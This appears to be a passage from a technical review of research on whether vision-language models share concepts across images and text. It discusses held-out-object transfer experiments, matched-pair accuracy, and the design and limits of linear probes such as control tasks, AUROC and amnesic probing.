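Another way to give the model more time is to let it reason in writing before it answers. With this change, GPT-4o scored 79% from both names and photos. Mistral's Pixtral-Large rose from 68% to 72% from names and from 56% to 71% from photos. Weak models benefited less, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point from photos. Venhoff and colleagues take the gains as support for late recognition. But once the model has written "okapi", the word is part of its input, and it can recall the facts as it would for any typed question. A model that connected many facts to the word and almost none to the photo would improve in the same way. The result shows that a model can get from the photo to the facts through the word, but it doesn't establish that the photo and the word share an internal state.

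Evidence for separate knowledge comes from teaching models new facts. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) reports that facts taught in one modality don't readily carry over to another. When the researchers updated facts a model already had, training with images carried over to text questions less well than training with text did to questions with images. Late recognition during the test can't explain a failure on a text question, because the question contains the name. It may still have contributed during training, if the new fact ended up in layers that only the photo route uses. In that case, late recognition would have produced separate knowledge, and both explanations would be true.

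Researchers have not settled on one cause of the gap. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists explanations from earlier work, including separate stored knowledge and separate processing of images and text.

### How many items come out right both ways?

A gap between two averages leaves out something that matched pairs can show, namely whether the model succeeds on the same items. In the example of the 100 animals, the model gets 80 right from the name and 60 from the photo. If it has two independent stores of knowledge, success on one route says nothing about success on the other, and the expected number right on both is

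100 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 48.

If there is one store and the photo route only loses things on the way to it, the model can't get an animal right from the photo that it gets wrong from the name. Up to 60 animals will then be right on both. (Lucky guesses from photos would bring the number down a little.)

| | Two independent stores | One store, with losses for photos | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 48 | 60 | 58 |
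| Right from the name only | 32 | 20 | 22 |
| Right from the photo only | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong on both | 8 | 20 | 18 |

Even if the model gets 58 right on both, it may have two separate stores, because two stores can produce that number if some animals are easier than others on both routes. Suppose 60 of the animals are familiar ones, such as cats and horses, which are common in both text and photos. The model gets all 60 right from the name and 56 right from the photo. The other 40 are rare, and it gets 20 right from the name and 4 right from the photo, so the totals are still 80 and 60. Suppose also that the two stores share nothing and are independent within each group. All 56 familiar animals it gets right from the photo are right on both, because it gets every familiar animal right from the name. It gets half the rare animals right from the name, so we expect 2 of the 4 to be right on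 both. The expected total is 56 + 2 = 58.

Comparing animals of similar familiarity removes this problem but leaves little data. In the example, the familiar animals can't show whether the model has one store of knowledge or two, because it knows all of them by name. The answer depends on whether the model gets 2 or 4 of the rare animals right from both the name and the photo, and a difference of two animals could easily be chance. A reliable test would need many more animals, or many questions about each.

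Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers. If a model wrongly answers that the okapi's closest living relative is the zebra rather than the giraffe, and does so whether it is given the name or a photo, it may well be using the same stored information in both cases. An unusual mistake is stronger evidence of this than a common one, because two separate stores of information could both contain a popular misconception.

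The studies of missing facts described above report averages, so they don't supply this count. Tests of agreement do check individual items, but mostly use material with an exact equivalent in both forms. An early test, *IsoBench* (2024), contains 1,887 problems. A mathematical function, for example, appears as a graph, a formula or code. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,200 multiple-choice items drawn from chess, chemistry, music and networks of connected points. A chess position, for instance, appears either as a picture of the board or as a line of standard notation.

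GPT-5 was right on 80.4% of these items from text and 63.2% from images, and gave the same answer to both versions of 62.7%. Tang and colleagues compare such figures with what independent solvers would achieve by chance. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, solvers with accuracies t and v agree on a share of items equal to

t × v + (1 − t) × (1 − v) / 3.

(Tang and colleagues use a version in which both solvers have the same accuracy.) For GPT-5 this comes to about 53%, and the maximum possible given its two accuracies is about 83%. The real figure is closer to 53%, and items that are easy in both forms would account for some of the excess.

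Low agreement here doesn't show separate knowledge either, because nobody removed the items that the model misread. On the network problems, GPT-5 scored 79.1% from a table of connections, 68.4% from a diagram, and 99.9% from both. Evidently it could solve nearly all of them, and most of its errors came from misreading the table or the diagram. Such large gains aren't typical, since *Compose and Fuse* (2025) found that adding the picture to the text on IsoBench problems brought little or no improvement.

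van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, did control for misreading. They asked 15 models the same questions as typed text, as an image of that text and as a mixture, and counted only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly from the image. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats 90.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 90.3%, while the lowest score was 6.6%. The two best are small models from 2025, so today's leading models may well be more consistent. But a picture of the word "cat", like the painted sign mentioned earlier, shows only the word, so a model could pass this test without connecting it to the animal.

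The colour and resolution of the text also affected performance, even when the model transcribed it correctly. A model may therefore sometimes give different answers about a photo and a name for reasons unrelated to the difference between seeing and reading. One could estimate how often this happens by showing the model two photos of the same animal, or asking the same question in two wordings, and counting how often its answers differ.

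Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, examined the activations of three models that accept sound as well as images. Each model received every multiple-choice item once as a sound and once as an image. Just before the model answered, a probe could predict its answer from the same few directions in the activations for both formats, even when the two answers differed. Some similarity is expected this close to the output. A second probe predicted whether the two answers would differ, and it did better with the rest of the activations than with those directions. So a difference in how the model processes the two formats can predict disagreement even if it lies outside the directions that encode the answers.

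### Defining a cat and spotting one

A model's knowledge can also seem inconsistent within a single modality. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) documents cases in which a model correctly answers the questions that people normally accept as evidence of understanding, yet doesn't grasp the concept. For example, a model might define a cat well and then misjudge which of several described animals fit the definition. Since both tasks can use text alone, neither poor image perception nor late recognition would explain the mismatch. The question would be whether the model uses the same internal state to define and to classify.

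But applying a definition takes skills that stating it doesn't. People who can recite football's offside rule still misjudge it during a match, and this hardly shows that they have two concepts of offside. A fair test would need a filter like the one for recognition, to check that the model can apply other definitions of similar difficulty. If it classifies dogs, horses and foxes correctly by their definitions and fails only with cats, a general weakness at classifying can't explain the failure.

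*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that people who can make something good can usually understand it too, whereas a generative model may produce impressive work without a matching level of understanding. Experiments with language and images supported this hypothesis, although the results varied with the task and the modality. For example, a model might write an excellent caption for a cat photo but fail to pick out the wrong caption among several. It could be using different representations of cats for the two tasks, or comparing captions could just be harder than writing one. If one network produces the work and another judges it, a mismatch between them isn't evidence about the concepts inside either.

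## Does learning about an object in one task help in another?

Most of the tests so far compare answers from a model that has finished training. Researchers can also control which tasks teach a model about an object. Suppose they delete every caption that mentions horses from a model's training data, but still let the model learn to recognise horses. If it then captions horse photos better than a model that never learned to recognise them, it has carried something over from recognition to captioning. Researchers call an object removed from one task's training a held-out object. Retraining the toy networks followed the same logic, because what a network learned through the word affected its response to the photo only if both led to a shared state.

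### Ten objects without captions

Gupta and colleagues ran this test on GPV-1 in 2021. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photos in which people have marked objects of 80 classes. GPV-1 learned up to four tasks: answering questions about a photo, captioning it, classifying an object cut out of it, and localisation, which means drawing a box around every instance of a named object. The researchers divided the 80 classes into three groups:

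- Ten classes, including horse, sheep and suitcase, did not appear in questions or captions.
- Ten others, including banana, laptop and train, did not appear in classification or localisation.
- The remaining 60, including cat, appeared in all four tasks.

The division was random, except that "person" was too common to hold out. Cats were not among the held-out objects, so the closest substitutes are horses and sheep.

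The researchers deleted questions and captions, not photos. If horses were held out, "What colour is the horse?" would be removed from training, but "Is it a sunny day?" could stay, even if the photo showed a horse.

They trained some copies of GPV-1 on a single task and one copy on all four. The last column below gives scores for a copy that learned all four tasks with nothing held out. Captioning scores measure similarity to human-written captions, and the other scores are out of 100.

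| Task | Objects | One task | Four tasks | Four tasks, nothing held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seen | 56.5 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Questions | Held out | 41.9 | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Captioning | Seen | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.997 |
| Captioning | Held out | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.939 |
| Localisation | Seen | 69.8 | 68.8 | 72.7 |
| Localisation | Held out | 16.4 | 25.0 | 76.0 |
| Classification | Seen | 83.1 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
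| Classification | Held out | 0.0 | 5.4 | 85.7 |

Training on all four tasks raised the score for held-out objects every time. To see how large these gains are, we can compare them with the gain from holding nothing out:

share of the gap closed = (four tasks − one task) / (nothing held out − one task)

This gives 26% for questions, 14% for localisation, 9% for captioning and 6% for classification. These shares are rough, because the copy with nothing held out also had more training data. Still, the other tasks didn't give GPV-1 most of what it could learn about a horse from captions.

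GPV-1 may have captioned held-out objects better partly because joint training made it better at captioning in general. Its captioning score rose by 0.053 for seen objects and by only 0.036 for held-out ones. General improvement can't explain the localisation and classification results, where scores rose for held-out objects but fell slightly for seen ones.

Gupta and colleagues also added the tasks in stages. A copy of GPV-1 trained only on questions and captions, none of which mentioned the ten held-out objects, scored 42.7 on questions about those objects. Adding localisation, which did include them, raised the score to 46.6, and adding classification raised it to 47.7. The corresponding captioning scores were 0.536, 0.559 and 0.560, so once GPV-1 had learned to locate the objects, learning to classify them made almost no difference to its captions. The paper doesn't include a control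 that adds localisation without the ten objects, which would separate the effect of learning about those objects from the effect of extra training.

The low scores aren't strong evidence of separate concepts either. Each training example raises the probability of the correct word and lowers the probability of the others. In classification, "banana" was never correct, so training made GPV-1 less likely to choose it. Something similar could happen in captioning. COCO has five captions for each photo, and the researchers deleted only those that contained the held-out word, so GPV-1 could still be trained on horse photos with captions that left out the word "horse". It might have had a good shared representation of horses but learned not to use the word in captions.

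### What GPV-1 shared from the start

Gupta and colleagues conclude that GPV-1 "reuses some concept knowledge across tasks". The held-out scores support this, but GPV-1 had some shared knowledge before it learned any of the four tasks. Its language encoder was BERT, a network that had already trained on books and Wikipedia, and whose weights the researchers kept fixed. GPV-1 also used BERT to choose its output words. It gave each word w the score

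score(w) = d · (A b)

where d is the vector that GPV-1 has computed from the photo and the instruction, b is BERT's encoding of w, and A is a matrix that GPV-1 learns. If BERT encodes "horse" much as it encodes "cow", the two words get similar scores. Learning to say "cow" would then bring GPV-1 part of the way to saying "horse", even if it had never used the word.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the copies that learned a single task also used BERT, and the one that learned only classification never named a held-out object correctly. The shared output was essential for classifying held-out objects. In a separate comparison, when the researchers gave each task its own output part and left the rest of GPV-1 unchanged, classification accuracy on held-out objects fell from 5.1% to zero, while accuracy on seen objects hardly changed. Scores on the other tasks fell much less. On questions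 about held-out objects, for example, the score fell from 46.9 to 45.9.

The result for classification has two possible explanations. The network may have had no common representation of bananas for its tasks to use, or it may have had one that training never connected to the word "banana" in the classifier's own output part. The experiment can't tell these apart because both would produce the same result.

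The visual part of GPV-1 also started from an object detector already trained on the detection data for the same split. That data presumably included horses, since the researchers held them out only from questions and captions. The detector in turn relied on ImageNet training, which Gupta and colleagues call "not ideal" but unavoidable. So even the copy that learned only to answer questions had probably already been trained on images of horses, and comparing against it may underestimate how much knowledge the tasks could share.

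### Later tests with held-out concepts

GPV-2, the direct successor to GPV-1, learned skills such as captioning from the usual datasets and learned about many more objects from web images. *Webly Supervised Concept Expansion for General Purpose Vision Models* (2022), which introduced GPV-2, reports that concepts from the web transferred to these skills, but that more work was needed, particularly on answering questions and localisation.

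Lu, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Unified-IO*, compared GPV-1 and GPV-2 with their own model on a benchmark that separates familiar concepts from new ones. In naming objects, GPV-1 scored 58.7 on familiar concepts and 0.8 on new ones, and GPV-2 scored 85.0 and 13.5. The largest version of Unified-IO scored 66.1 and 60.1, a much smaller gap. But in this benchmark "new" means absent from a few standard datasets such as COCO and ImageNet. Unified-IO was trained on 95 datasets, and Lu and colleagues give their broad coverage of concepts as a reason for the small gap. They think the model very likely transfers knowledge between tasks as well, but the "new" concepts weren't truly held out, because they could have appeared elsewhere in its training data.

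More recent tests often use models that can also generate images from text, which adds a fourth task to the three in the original question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models*, drew artificial watch faces that showed the time, the weather and a battery level, so that they could control which attributes appeared in each task. They made selected attributes rare in the questions and captions but kept them in the image-generation data. Models trained on image generation as well as questions and captions recognised the rare attributes much better than models trained only on questions and captions, so learning to draw an attribute had helped the models recognise it.

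The benefit of joint training was greater when the model took in and produced images in the same form, for example as the same kind of vector. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying a random but reversible transformation to the incoming image vectors. Like the ninety-degree rotation in the toy layer described earlier, this removes no information. Models trained on a single task could adapt, and their accuracy on questions changed by at most 1.6 points. But the benefit of joint training became much weaker and sometimes turned into a disadvantage.

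A lack of transfer can therefore come from a mismatch in form. The information about rainy weather was still available in both tasks, but the models had difficulty applying what they had learned about it in one task to the other. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that small networks reuse their weights more readily when information arrives in the same form. Zhang and colleagues traced the benefit mainly to relationships that the language model had learned, not to better features from the adapter.

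### When one task gets in the way of another

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Lu and colleagues trained a version of Unified-IO with 776 million parameters, leaving out a different group of tasks each time. Leaving out text tasks, such as classifying sentences, raised its score for naming objects from 50.3 to 56.1. Leaving out captioning raised its score on questions about photos from 65.7 to 68.0. They suggest that captioning takes up a lot of the model's capacity because it has to learn to write freely, whereas most questions need only a short answer.

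Training Unified-IO without captioning lowered its score for naming objects only slightly, from 50.3 to 49.7. This suggests that captions added little to the model's ability to name objects, but the two tasks could still share a concept. Unified-IO also learned from millions of labelled photos, so it may have had little left to gain from captions.

Negative transfer is not good evidence of separate concepts. If two tasks used completely separate parts of a network, training on one wouldn't affect the other, just as retraining the word's wires in toy network B left its answers to the photo unchanged. Negative transfer suggests that the tasks use the same weights. They may use those weights for different things, or training on one task may disturb a representation that both need.

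Gato's results on new control tasks, mentioned earlier, also include gains and losses that have little to do with concepts. Google DeepMind used versions with 364 million parameters, to save computing power, and kept four tasks out of their initial training. One version trained on all the remaining data, another only on control tasks of the same kind as the new one, and a third only on images and text. A fourth started from random weights. Each then trained on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task. (The researchers would have preferred to put demonstrations in the prompt, but Gato's context window was too short to hold enough of them.)

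| New task | What the model receives | Effect of first training only on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | No images | No benefit |
| Robotic assembly | No images | Negative transfer |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Natural-looking simulated images | A gain |
| Atari boxing | Images unlike the other training data | No benefit; random weights seemed to work best |

The only gain came when the new task used images that looked like ordinary photos, as one would expect if Gato was reusing what it had learned about processing images. In the two tasks without images, training on all the remaining data worked best, so variety in the data wasn't harmful in itself. In the apple task, the version trained only on similar control tasks already came close to the maximum reward, so adding the other data brought no visible benefit.

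If a model captions cats better after training on labelled cat photos, the improvement might come from better features for fur and outlines. One control would be to train a second model on an equal number of labelled photos of other furry animals. If it improved just as much at captioning cats, the gain would not depend on anything specific to cats.

### Can images change how a model handles text?

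None of these results connects photos to text-only dialogue. To test for that connection, researchers can train a model on images and then test it on text alone. The overall effect is often small. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained models from scratch on different mixtures of data. Adding text improved performance on every group of questions about images. Adding data about understanding images slightly lowered scores on language tests. The researchers attribute most of this loss to the text that accompanies images, which differs from ordinary text. In further experiments with artificial scenes, where they could insert or remove individual concepts, knowledge transferred better for some concepts than for others.

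An average over general language tests could easily hide a change in how a model handles words for visible things. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change with a set of text-only questions called TaxonomiGQA. The researchers compared seven language models with vision-language models built from them through further training. A typical question describes a scene, mentions a dog, and asks whether there are any mammals in it. To get credit, a model also had to answer correctly when the researchers replaced "mammals" with each of four wrong categories, such as "fruits".

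In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which also had a large gap between names and photos in the tests of factual knowledge. Qin and colleagues also asked the questions without the descriptions, to check that the vision-language models hadn't memorised answers from the original photo dataset. Most of the models then did little better than chance.

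Qin and colleagues conclude that the extra training on images left the models' knowledge of categories much as it was, but made them better at using it in a task. When asked directly, for example, whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The internal arrangement of categories was also nearly the same in both models of each pair, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99.

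They examined this more closely in one pair of models from the Qwen2.5 family. They measured how similar the activations for a word such as "dog" in the description were to those for "mammal" in the question, relative to the wrong categories. This similarity generally predicted correct answers better in the vision-language model than in the other model. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, so the similarity may not have produced the better answers.

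Images might help because members of some categories look alike. Horses resemble other equines, for example, but vertebrates include both fish and birds. Qin and colleagues found that visual similarity predicted the vision-language model's accuracy, with an estimated effect of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). The estimate for the original language model was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which was not statistically significant. They take this as preliminary evidence that visual similarity matters specifically to the vision-language model, but given the standard errors, the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

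The images may not have caused the improvement. Further training also gave the models more text, and Qin and colleagues point out that they didn't separate the effect of the images from that of the text. Much of that text may well have been questions about scenes, which would be good practice for a test of the same kind. Training the original language models on the same text without the images would show how much of the gain remains.

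### A better method, not a better concept

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial task to separate the effect of images from that of practice with text. A small transformer read a list such as "red circle, green triangle", and was then told that the circle went with item A and the triangle with item B. When asked about red, it had to answer "item A". It trained on lists of up to eight objects and had perfect accuracy on these, but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

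The researchers then continued training with pictures of the coloured shapes instead of the written list, and later with a mixture of 20% picture problems and 80% text problems. None of these problems had more than eight objects. After this training, the model was 69.5% accurate on longer lists given entirely in text.

Training on pictures improved the model's performance on text by changing how it looked things up, not by teaching it more about circles or red. The researchers found this by copying activations between runs to see how the model matched colours to shapes. After training on text alone, it relied almost entirely on position, in effect retrieving the second shape because it needed the second item in the list. This fails when the list is longer than any in training. Because a red circle can be anywhere in a picture, the model learned from pictures to match by content instead. It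 kept this method, which would work just as well for made-up words, when it returned to text.

A picture also takes up many more positions in the input than a short list does. To test whether this alone explained the improvement, Buzeta and colleagues added meaningless filler tokens to the text-only training. This raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, a gain about 63% as large as the one from pictures. Using pictures and filler together raised it to 83.6%. So exposure to more positions may account for a good part of the original improvement, but pictures seem to contribute something else.

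Larger models show a similar pattern. On a text-only task that required two lookup steps, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, and the language model it was built from scored 62.6%. The vision-language versions also relied more on matching by content. So if a vision-language model answers text questions about cats better than its predecessor, it might have become better at finding relevant information in a text without connecting the word "cat" to anything it learned from photos.

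### Teaching something that only pictures contain

A stronger test would teach a model a fact only through pictures and then ask for it in text, because better lookup methods or practice with the question format wouldn't supply the fact. For instance, researchers could train a model to draw an invented animal that always has six legs, without ever stating the number, and then ask how many legs it has.

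*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) tests this by teaching models knowledge through the images they learn to generate, then checking whether they can use that knowledge to answer text-only questions. The knowledge transferred directly but incompletely, and the extent varied substantially between models and categories of knowledge. The paper also cites earlier work on "modal aphasia", in which a model can reproduce a picture it has learned but struggles to describe it in words.

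*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes a test in the opposite direction. The researchers used text to teach a model profiles of characters they had invented. They checked with text questions that it had learned the profiles, then asked it to draw the characters or images associated with them. Because the characters were invented, the model is unlikely to have seen matching pictures before. GPV-1's test with horses lacked this safeguard.

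In both of these tests, the model starts from words and produces either text or an image, so they are mainly evidence about whether it uses a shared concept to produce both. A model could pass them and still process photos of the six-legged animal separately from text about it. To test whether the model uses a shared concept to process both kinds of input, researchers would have to teach the fact through input photos and then ask about the animal by name. The name would have to appear with some of the photos during training so that the model could link it to the animal. But the fact would have to stay out of the text, since otherwise the model could learn it from the words alone.

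## Can one probe find "cat" in both photos and text?

Researchers can look for "cat" directly in a model's activations by training a probe, the small classifier mentioned earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the promise and the shortcomings of this method. The simplest kind is a linear probe, and to make one for cats, a researcher would:

1. Collect photos with and without cats, and label them.
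2. Run each photo through the model, keeping the model's weights fixed, and record the activations h at one layer (often an average over the image's patches).
3. Use most of the photos to find a vector of weights w and a threshold b that separate the two groups.
4. Test the result on the remaining photos.

The probe answers "cat" whenever

w · h > b

where w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Step 3 commonly uses logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

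p(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − w · h)),

and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The researcher can repeat all this at every layer to see where "cat" becomes readable.

w defines a direction in the space of activations, and b sets how far along it an activation must lie to count as a cat. Researchers keep the probe this simple because the next layer of the network also starts by computing weighted sums, so the network could use any information that a linear probe can detect.

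### Two good probes, nothing shared

As the rotated toy layer showed earlier, one probe can succeed on photos and another on words even if the two read different directions. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tested for 278 attributes, such as "is eaten" and "grows on trees", across 1,854 kinds of object, using a separate probe for each attribute and each model. The models included image encoders trained only on images and language models trained only on text. These two groups did about equally well, even on attributes that aren't visual, but they were unconnected networks, so they can't have shared an internal state.

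A stronger test is to train a probe on text and apply it to photos without changing w or b, then repeat the test by training on photos and applying the probe to text.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the word "cat" produces (2, 0) while the word "dog" produces (0, 0). A probe trained on these words compares the first number with a threshold of 1, so w = (1, 0) and b = 1. The table shows the results of applying this probe to photos in three imaginary models.

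| Model | Cat photo | Dog photo | Text probe's scores | Text probe's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (0, 5) | 2 and 0 | Cat, not cat |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 5 and 3 | Cat, cat |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | Not cat, not cat |

In model 1, the photos are far from the words, but only in the number that the probe ignores. Transfer can therefore be perfect despite a modality gap, the separation of image vectors and text vectors into different regions. Real models also have this gap. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could perfectly tell image tokens from caption tokens as they entered the language model.

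In model 2, the probe calls everything a cat. It has the right direction, since the cat photo still scores higher than the dog photo, but the threshold is wrong for photos. Researchers can fix this by subtracting each modality's average before applying the probe. The average first number is 1 for the words and 4 for the photos, so after subtraction cats score 1 and dogs −1 in both, and a threshold of 0 works. (The two sets need similar proportions of cats, or the averages will differ for that reason too.)

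In model 3, no threshold would separate the two photos, because the text probe gives them the same score. A probe trained on the photos would use the second number and classify them correctly, but it would fail on the words.

The text probe classifies about half the photos correctly in both model 2 and model 3, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the threshold is misplaced or the direction is different. AUROC can distinguish the two because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cat scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cat, counting ties as half. AUROC is 1 for model 2 and 0.5, or chance, for model 3.

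A misplaced threshold is a practical problem even within text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise unsafe prompts in one collection still had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 on another. But the threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19 to 34% in the second.

Transfer can also work in one direction only. Suppose cat photos produce (2, 4) and dog photos (0, 0), because the second number responds to something visible, such as pointed ears. The text probe still works on the photos. A probe trained on the photos would use both numbers, and the line midway between the two photos is

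first number + 2 × second number = 5.

The word "cat" scores only 2 on this scale, so the photo probe misses it. The photos and the word share some information about cats, but the photo probe depends on information found only in photos.

### Transfer in real networks

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) ran the published test closest to this question in *Reading Between the Layers*. They trained classifiers to recognise 143 kinds of object from photos, then tested them on pictures of the objects' printed names, and also did the reverse. They compared three vision encoders of about 1 billion parameters each. CLIP was trained on images with captions, while DINO and MAE were trained on images without captions or labels.

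In CLIP, classifiers trained and tested on photos began to improve steeply 40% of the way through the network, and those trained and tested on printed words did so at 60%. Transfer, where a classifier is trained on one and tested on the other, rose noticeably only after 90%. In DINO and MAE, the classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of input did well by 60 to 70% of the way through, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer. These two encoders could recognise both a photo of a horse and the printed word "horse", but did not connect them in a way a linear classifier could use.

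These results could come from different directions, as in model 3, or from misplaced thresholds, as in model 2. Karki and colleagues report accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and they average photo-to-text and text-to-photo transfer, which would hide any difference between them. A second test, which matched photos to words by similarity without a trained classifier, was also near chance for DINO and MAE. That makes a misplaced threshold less likely to be the whole explanation.

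Captions probably account for much of CLIP's advantage, since training pulls each image's final representation towards that of its caption. Karki and colleagues cite earlier work finding that about half of CLIP's training images contain text, usually repeated in the caption. Photos of horses and pictures of the word "horse" could therefore both end up close to captions about horses. But captions may not be essential. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images, showed clear transfer in its deep layers. Versions with 300 million and 2 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion images, did not. Because the largest model also had more training data, we can't tell whether size or data made the difference.

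Printed words are images, so they pass through the same encoder as photos. Typed words reach a vision-language model by another route, so they are a harder test. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using emotions instead of objects. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accepts text, sound and images. For each of five emotions, they gave it 25 examples in each modality, and they trained probes to tell the emotions apart.

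Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A probe trained on images classified 56.8% of the texts correctly, and one trained on sound classified 55.8%. All six combinations of training and test modality beat chance, and results were best on text. These figures may understate how much the modalities share. Before applying a probe, the researchers subtracted the average of the modality it was trained on, even when testing it on another. As in model 2, a probe could then have the right direction and still give wrong answers.

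Probes tend to do worse on unfamiliar data, so Wang and colleagues also moved a probe between two collections of text. Its accuracy fell by about 16 points. The drop was about 26 points larger when they moved a probe between modalities, so changing modality lowers accuracy beyond the effect of unfamiliar data.

Transfer to text was best at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers, where some resemblance is expected anyway. In CLIP, transfer also came in the late layers.

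*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, by contrast, claims in its title that alignment happens much earlier. The 2026 paper uses a different method. It takes a model's activations for a word at some layer, generates an image that produces similar activations there, and checks whether another model recognises what the image shows. If it does, the word's activations must contain some visual information. But an image made to match a word can pass this test at a layer where ordinary photos of the same thing produce quite different activations, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that probes transfer only in later layers.

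### Is the probe really reading "cat"?

A probe has one weight for each activation, often thousands in all, so it may learn a property that the network never made explicit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes on text. They gave each distinct word a random label, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might get label 1, "dog" label 2 and "table" label 1. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The check yields a measure called selectivity:

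selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe identifies animal words with 95% accuracy but also scores 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and we can infer little about the network from its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy.

A high control score isn't always the probe's fault. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. For example, if the activations identify each word exactly, even a simple probe could use them to look up the word's label.

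Studies of images often shuffle the labels instead. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), probes on the visual representations of the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT scored 10.4% on shuffled labels for broad kinds of object and 4.7% for dog breeds. Karki and colleagues also got results near chance with shuffled labels. But when each photo has its own random label, even a probe that memorised every training photo would score near chance on new ones, so this check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's.

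Testing a text probe on photos is a better safeguard against memorisation, because the probe has had no photos to memorise. Researchers could also give each animal a random label, train a probe on the animals' names and test it on photos of them. High accuracy would be good evidence of a shared concept, since only the animal's identity connects the photo with the label.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that often accompanies cats. Suppose 80% of cat photos contain a sofa, but only 10% of the other photos do. A probe that detected sofas would correctly classify 80% of the cat photos and 90% of the others, for an average of 85%. Testing the probe on both photos and text doesn't solve this problem, because texts about cats may mention sofas too. A probe that transfers well between them might have found a shared concept of sofa rather than of cat.

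Researchers can fix this by choosing examples that separate cats from sofas. If sofas are equally common in photos with and without cats, the sofa detector's accuracy falls to 50%. Researchers can also include hard negatives, which are non-cats that resemble cats or appear in similar settings, such as foxes and dogs on sofas. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used hard negatives to test whether probes trained to detect harmful prompts in English also worked in other languages. The probes transferred less well to languages with fewer resources, a weakness that tests with easy negatives had not shown.

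Broader categories can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the transfer of their emotion probes depended mostly on two general properties, how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. When they removed the directions for these two properties, accuracy fell to 17.6%, slightly below chance. A cat probe could depend on a shared representation of small furry animals. To rule this out, the non-cats in the test should include rabbits and small dogs as well as cars.

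Researchers can also run the same probe on a model with random weights, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) does. If the probe works equally well there, the information was easy to read from the input and need not have come from training. The paper compared language models with vision-language counterparts on text that described shapes, and found that training with images had not given the vision-language models' representations of the text any more visual structure.

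### Readable but unused

Even if a probe detects "cat", that doesn't show that the model uses the same information. Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training language networks on some tasks that required a grammatical property, such as verb tense, and others that didn't. Probes detected the property about equally well in both. They did so even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so the property can't simply have been left over from earlier training.

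Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For a single direction w, the removal replaces h with

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

Afterwards w · h′ is 0 for every input, so the original probe can no longer tell cats from anything else. If the model's captions stay the same, the model wasn't using that direction to write them. Elazar and colleagues applied their method to the language model BERT and found that how well probes could read a property did not predict how much that property affected BERT's choice of words.

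Removing one direction may leave copies of the information elsewhere. Suppose a cat photo produces (2, 2) and a dog photo (0, 0). If the text probe reads the first number, removing that direction leaves (0, 2) for the cat and (0, 0) for the dog, and a new probe can still separate them perfectly. The model could still use the second number, so unchanged captions wouldn't show that it doesn't use "cat". *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

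Vision-language models can fail to use much of the information that probes find in them. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) showed models pairs of simulated physics videos, where only one video in each pair contained enough information to answer a question about the outcome. Probes trained on one kind of scene could identify the unanswerable cases in another, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. The researchers chose the best layer using labels from the test scenes, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model they examined, declined to answer only 28% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt didn't encourage it to decline.

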